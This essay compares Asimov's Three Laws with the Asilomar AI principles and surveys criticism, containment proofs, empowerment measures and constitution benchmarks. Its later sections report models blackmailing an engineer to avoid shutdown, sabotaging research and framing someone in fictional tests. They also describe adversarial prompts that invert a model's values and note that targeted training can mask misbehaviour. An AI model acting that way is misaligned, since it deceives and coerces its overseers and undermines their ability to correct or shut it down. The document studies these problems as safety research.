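This British document is the most plausible link between Asimov and Asilomar. Boden and colleagues note that a 2015 paper on research priorities for AI cited their principles. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, was one of its three authors. Some of the wording is also similar. Under the EPSRC's second rule, people should design and operate robots to comply with "fundamental rights & freedoms, including privacy", and under principle 11 they should design and operate AI to be compatible with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". But this language is common in ethics codes, and a citation in a paper by one FLI founder does not show that the drafters at Asilomar worked from the British rules. If the British rules did influence them, they passed on the idea of a short numbered list but little of Asimov's content.

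The Yale law professor Jack Balkin also applied the idea of robot laws to people. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, a lecture he gave in October 2016 and published in 2017, he argued that the real "laws of robotics" are the legal and policy principles for how human beings use robots, algorithms and AI. He warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the mistake of attributing human intentions and agency to these machines. Chesterman mentions reports from 2007 that South Korea, by contrast, considered basing a Robot Ethics Charter on Asimov's own laws.

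The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, keeps the wording of Asimov's Three Laws but states that they must be regarded as "directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", because they cannot be converted into machine code. On this reading, the laws and the Asilomar principles address the same people, which would remove the biggest mismatch between the two lists. But the reading strains the text of the laws. The Third Law, for example, would become an instruction to manufacturers to make their robots durable. The reading also appears in a recital, the part of a resolution that gives reasons, and the resolution only made recommendations to the European Commission.

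In the same month, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published the clearest exception to the trend. In Winfield's abridged version, the first eight articles of its ethical guidelines cover the conduct of the society's members, including fairness, respect for privacy and a duty not to use AI with the intention of harming others. Article 9 requires AI itself to follow those policies "in the same manner as the members". That is closer to Asimov than anything in the Asilomar principles, because it gives duties to the machine. But AI has to comply only to become "a member or a quasi-member of society", so the article is more like a condition of entry than the safety device Asimov imagined.

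## Do both lists fail because they are broad rules without a technical mechanism?

Critics have raised two objections that could apply to both lists: they leave their most important words undefined, and they do not explain how to make a machine comply. Most of these critics had only one list in mind, though, and the objections do not fit both equally well.

### Undefined words

The word "harm" makes the Three Laws difficult to apply. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine a home robot whose owner is about to go out. The First Law covers harm that a robot allows as well as harm it causes, so the robot should apparently block the door because traffic might injure the owner. But the owner could also come to harm at home. Similarly, a drug can have harmful side effects, and withholding it can be harmful too. They conclude that the law would be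 impossible to follow. That is too strong if a robot may compare risks, as nurses do, but the First Law contains no instruction to do so.

Patrick Lin made a similar complaint about the Asilomar principles. He told Gizmodo that people at the conference talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values are, a question he thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with. But an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values, he said, would be "a terrible technology or even weapon", so better alignment makes the choice of values matter more.

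Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), a research team of the Federation of German Scientists (VDW), went through most of the list principle by principle in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. They found "numerous undefined legal terms" and asked who has the right to define them. Their best example concerns principle 23, under which superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals. They point out that being rich and following religious rules literally are both widespread ideals in parts of the world. A woman's right to an abortion and the protection of unborn life each have more than a billion supporters, so counting supporters won't show which a superintelligence should serve.

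Unlike Lin and Hendrycks and his co-authors, the German team of Bartosch and colleagues discusses both lists, and it is much more favorable to Asimov. They want developers to program ethical principles irrevocably into every AI, above all that it cannot harm a person under any conceivable circumstances. They describe this as in line with Asimov's laws, which they say Asimov considered necessary but not sufficient. Their proposal therefore depends on the word "harm", although they object to words like "beneficial".

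Vagueness matters less in a rule for people, because they can argue about what it means and agree on a narrower version. A robot obeying the First Law has to interpret it alone, perhaps in seconds.

Anthony Aguirre's defence of vagueness as a strength at that early stage relies on this difference. He was talking about principle 1, on beneficial intelligence, and considered it crucial that developers think about the consequences of their tools and don't just make them "better, stronger, and faster". A loose word can prompt such thinking. The defence works less well for principle 10, because an engineer who has to assure people that a system's goals match human values needs to know which values to test for. Mohan's complaint that the list was too vague seems fair for that principle.

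### No way to make a machine comply

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* identifies three assumptions behind the Three Laws: that programmers are willing to build the laws into their machines, that they can, and that the machines cannot later get around the laws by themselves. If all three held, the only remaining task would be to choose good rules. The European Parliament rejected the second assumption when it said nobody could convert the laws into machine code.

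The paper predates the Asilomar conference, so it criticises only Asimov, but its three assumptions are useful for examining the later list too. The Asilomar principles are mostly an attempt to make developers willing to comply, though they include no penalties for firms that refuse. They do not enable anyone to build a compliant machine, nor do they stop the machine from changing afterwards.

The paper's main result is a proof that no program can check every other program for harm. Any program T can be put inside a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T finishes, so a checker that worked on every program would also reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing showed that no method can decide this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

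This result rules out a universal test, but engineers can still prove properties of restricted kinds of program, as they do for train scheduling. The paper argues that a superintelligence would be too general for such restrictions. Principle 6 fits the result fairly well, since it requires AI systems to be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible".

Bartosch and colleagues asked how anyone could technically implement the protection in principles 6 and 7. They also thought that principle 7, on finding out why a system caused harm, was partly impossible to satisfy. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, already behaved in ways that nobody could reconstruct from their algorithms.

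### "Runaround": a mechanism that fails

Asimov's robots do have a mechanism, the positronic brain, but they still get into trouble. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch a material they need to survive. They give the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. Speedy is an expensive model whose makers strengthened the Third Law, and the pool where the material lies is dangerous. The robot ends up circling the pool.

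Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 2, while the danger pushes it away with a strength of 10/d, where d is the distance to the pool. The robot advances at d = 10, where the push is 1, and retreats at d = 2, where the push is 5. The two balance at d = 5, where the push is also 2, and the robot can circle the pool at that distance. A more urgent order with a strength of 5 would bring it to d = 2, but not to the pool.

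In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recount that Speedy escapes only when a human deliberately walks into danger and the First Law outweighs everything else.

As written, the Second Law outranks the Third, so Speedy should have gone straight to the pool whatever the risk to itself. But the brain in the story treats the laws as forces of varying strength, so a strong Third Law can offset a weak Second Law. The laws fail here even though they have a mechanism, because the mechanism doesn't follow the written ranking. A story doesn't prove anything about real machines, but any engineer who turns an order of priority into numerical weights could make the same mistake.

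The Asilomar principles have no technical mechanism comparable to the positronic brain, which implements Asimov's laws in his stories. Principle 2 calls for funding research that might fill this gap, and principle 10 describes what a solution must achieve. But principle 10 is not a specification, because nobody can check a system against "human values" until somebody defines them. The objection that the principles lack a mechanism is therefore accurate, but it is a weaker criticism of a research agenda than of rules supposed to be running inside a robot.

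### Empowerment: replacing the words with a number

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed doing without verbal rules altogether. They argued that the robots of the time could not act on an instruction such as "do no harm". They noted that even people disagree about what it means, since lawyers argue in court about what counts as harm. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) described their approach as "bottom-up", in contrast to top-down philosophical definitions of how machines should behave.

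Their replacement is a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is its sensor reading afterwards. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, the number of bits of information about A that can be obtained from S′. The maximum is over p(a), every possible way of choosing between actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do and not on what it does.

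Suppose a person at home can reach four distinct places, each by a different action. Where they end up shows which of the four actions they took, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If a robot locks a door and leaves only two places within reach, their empowerment falls to 1 bit. Someone who cannot move has 0 bits. Unpredictability also lowers empowerment. If each of two actions leads to the wrong place one time in ten, empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

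Salge and Polani matched three versions of this quantity to the Three Laws:

- **First Law:** the robot acts to keep the human's empowerment high. In one simulation, the best position for the robot was in front of a laser that was harmless to it but blocked the person's way.
- **Second Law:** the robot maximises the influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses. This keeps it where the person can affect it and encourages it to react predictably, so the person could learn gestures that direct it. That is still far from obeying spoken orders.
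- **Third Law:** the robot maintains its own empowerment. A broken robot has none, so it avoids damage.

The home robot can calculate that locking the owner in lowers the owner's empowerment, so it should leave the door open. But the answer depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Over ten seconds, access to the street adds options, but over ten minutes it might lead to an accident that removes them all. Designers have to choose this time horizon, and Salge and Polani accept that their method suits immediate dangers, such as a bullet or a pit, better than long-term ones. Computing time also rises steeply as the horizon gets longer.

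The robot also needs a good model of the person. In one computer game, a companion character driven by empowerment kept avoiding the player because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. The researchers had to add an assumption of trust. Designers must also decide how to weigh the three quantities, which raises the same problem as in "Runaround". The measure also treats all options alike, so a person gains empowerment from having a gun within reach. Salge and Polani presented their simulations as proofs of principle and did not claim a complete account of ethical behaviour.

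### Written rules in a robot's prompt

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" By 2025, engineers could paste the text of the laws into a language model's prompt. The team calls a set of rules used this way a constitution, and it built the ASIMOV Benchmark to test how well different constitutions work.

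The researchers started with everyday scenes filmed by robots and people, and used AI models to edit hazards into them. They added questions based on hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model being tested judged whether each instruction violated the constitution, and its score was the share of answers that matched human judgements. In an "adversary" version, the researchers prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. This imitates a model with bad values, so any good judgement should come from the rules.

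Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, applied the same method to fiction. They had a model recall decisions by machines in 824 works and invent alternatives. The main results cover 189 answers on which all the human raters agreed, drawn from six works including "Runaround". The machines' decisions in the original works matched the raters' judgement only 21.2% of the time.

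Both papers report scores for the Three Laws, using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Best set of 128 generated rules | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

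The Three Laws do surprisingly well, but the first row is a poor baseline. Without a constitution, the researchers had to ask whether an instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule. The adversary prompt also directly reverses the answer to that question. On the hospital questions, Gemini scored slightly lower with the Three Laws than without them (87.6% against 89.7%), and GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher (92.0% against 90.6%). The laws probably add little to a model that already has reasonable judgement.

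The generated rules are a fairer comparison, and the Three Laws score well below them when the model's values are bad. The researchers attribute this to short, general rules leaving more to interpretation. A rule against leaving a fenced area means the same thing to a well-meaning model and a malicious one, whereas "harm" may not. If that is right, these scores measure the effect of the undefined words that critics have long complained about. The drawback of the more detailed rules is their length, since the best constitution on the ASIMOV Benchmark ran to about 300,000 characters.

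Amending the laws did not reliably help. The researchers had a model look for problems in a rule and rewrite it, for example to let a robot bound by the First Law perform life-saving surgery. One round of amendment raised the Three Laws' normal score on the fiction test but cut the adversary score from 70.9% to 45.0%. This may be because an exception for minimising harm leaves more to the model's judgement.

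In another experiment, a second model checked commands from a self-driving system that an attacker had compromised. It judged five of seven situations correctly with Asimov's laws, including the Zeroth Law, and all seven with an amended version. But a model with no constitution also judged all seven correctly when prompted to reason first and reminded that the situation was real.

All these scores measure whether a model recognises a bad instruction, which is easier than behaving well over a long task. The fiction test also used only three raters and stories already covered in the model's training data. Models still misapply their rules, as in a live video demonstration where one objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a model needs common sense to interpret the one it has.

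### Written rules in training

Developers can also use a constitution to train a model. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this out of Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

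Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data consisted of examples in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model, which is not tempted itself, gives advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. Three million tokens (fragments of text) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the best temptation examples, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit.

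The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They included the stories because they suspected that models had learned from science fiction to associate AI with bad behaviour. Asimov had also set out to replace stories about dangerous robots.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The harmful effect of the documents about bad behavior tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference which kind of document a model had read. These results conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that their improvements survived later training, though the two studies used different models and documents.

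Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover particular scenarios and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others. Training on cases that resembled the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so such training could hide a problem instead of fixing it. Even after training on documents about the constitution, a model gave different answers about its own beliefs and about Claude's, which suggests it had not fully taken on Claude's character. The researchers call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

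Developers can now put a sentence as loose as the First Law into a prompt or a training set and measure the difference it makes. The objection that nobody can program a machine with broad English rules was reasonable in 2017, but it no longer holds. Developers still cannot give the assurance that principle 10 calls for, that a system's behaviour will match human values for as long as it operates.
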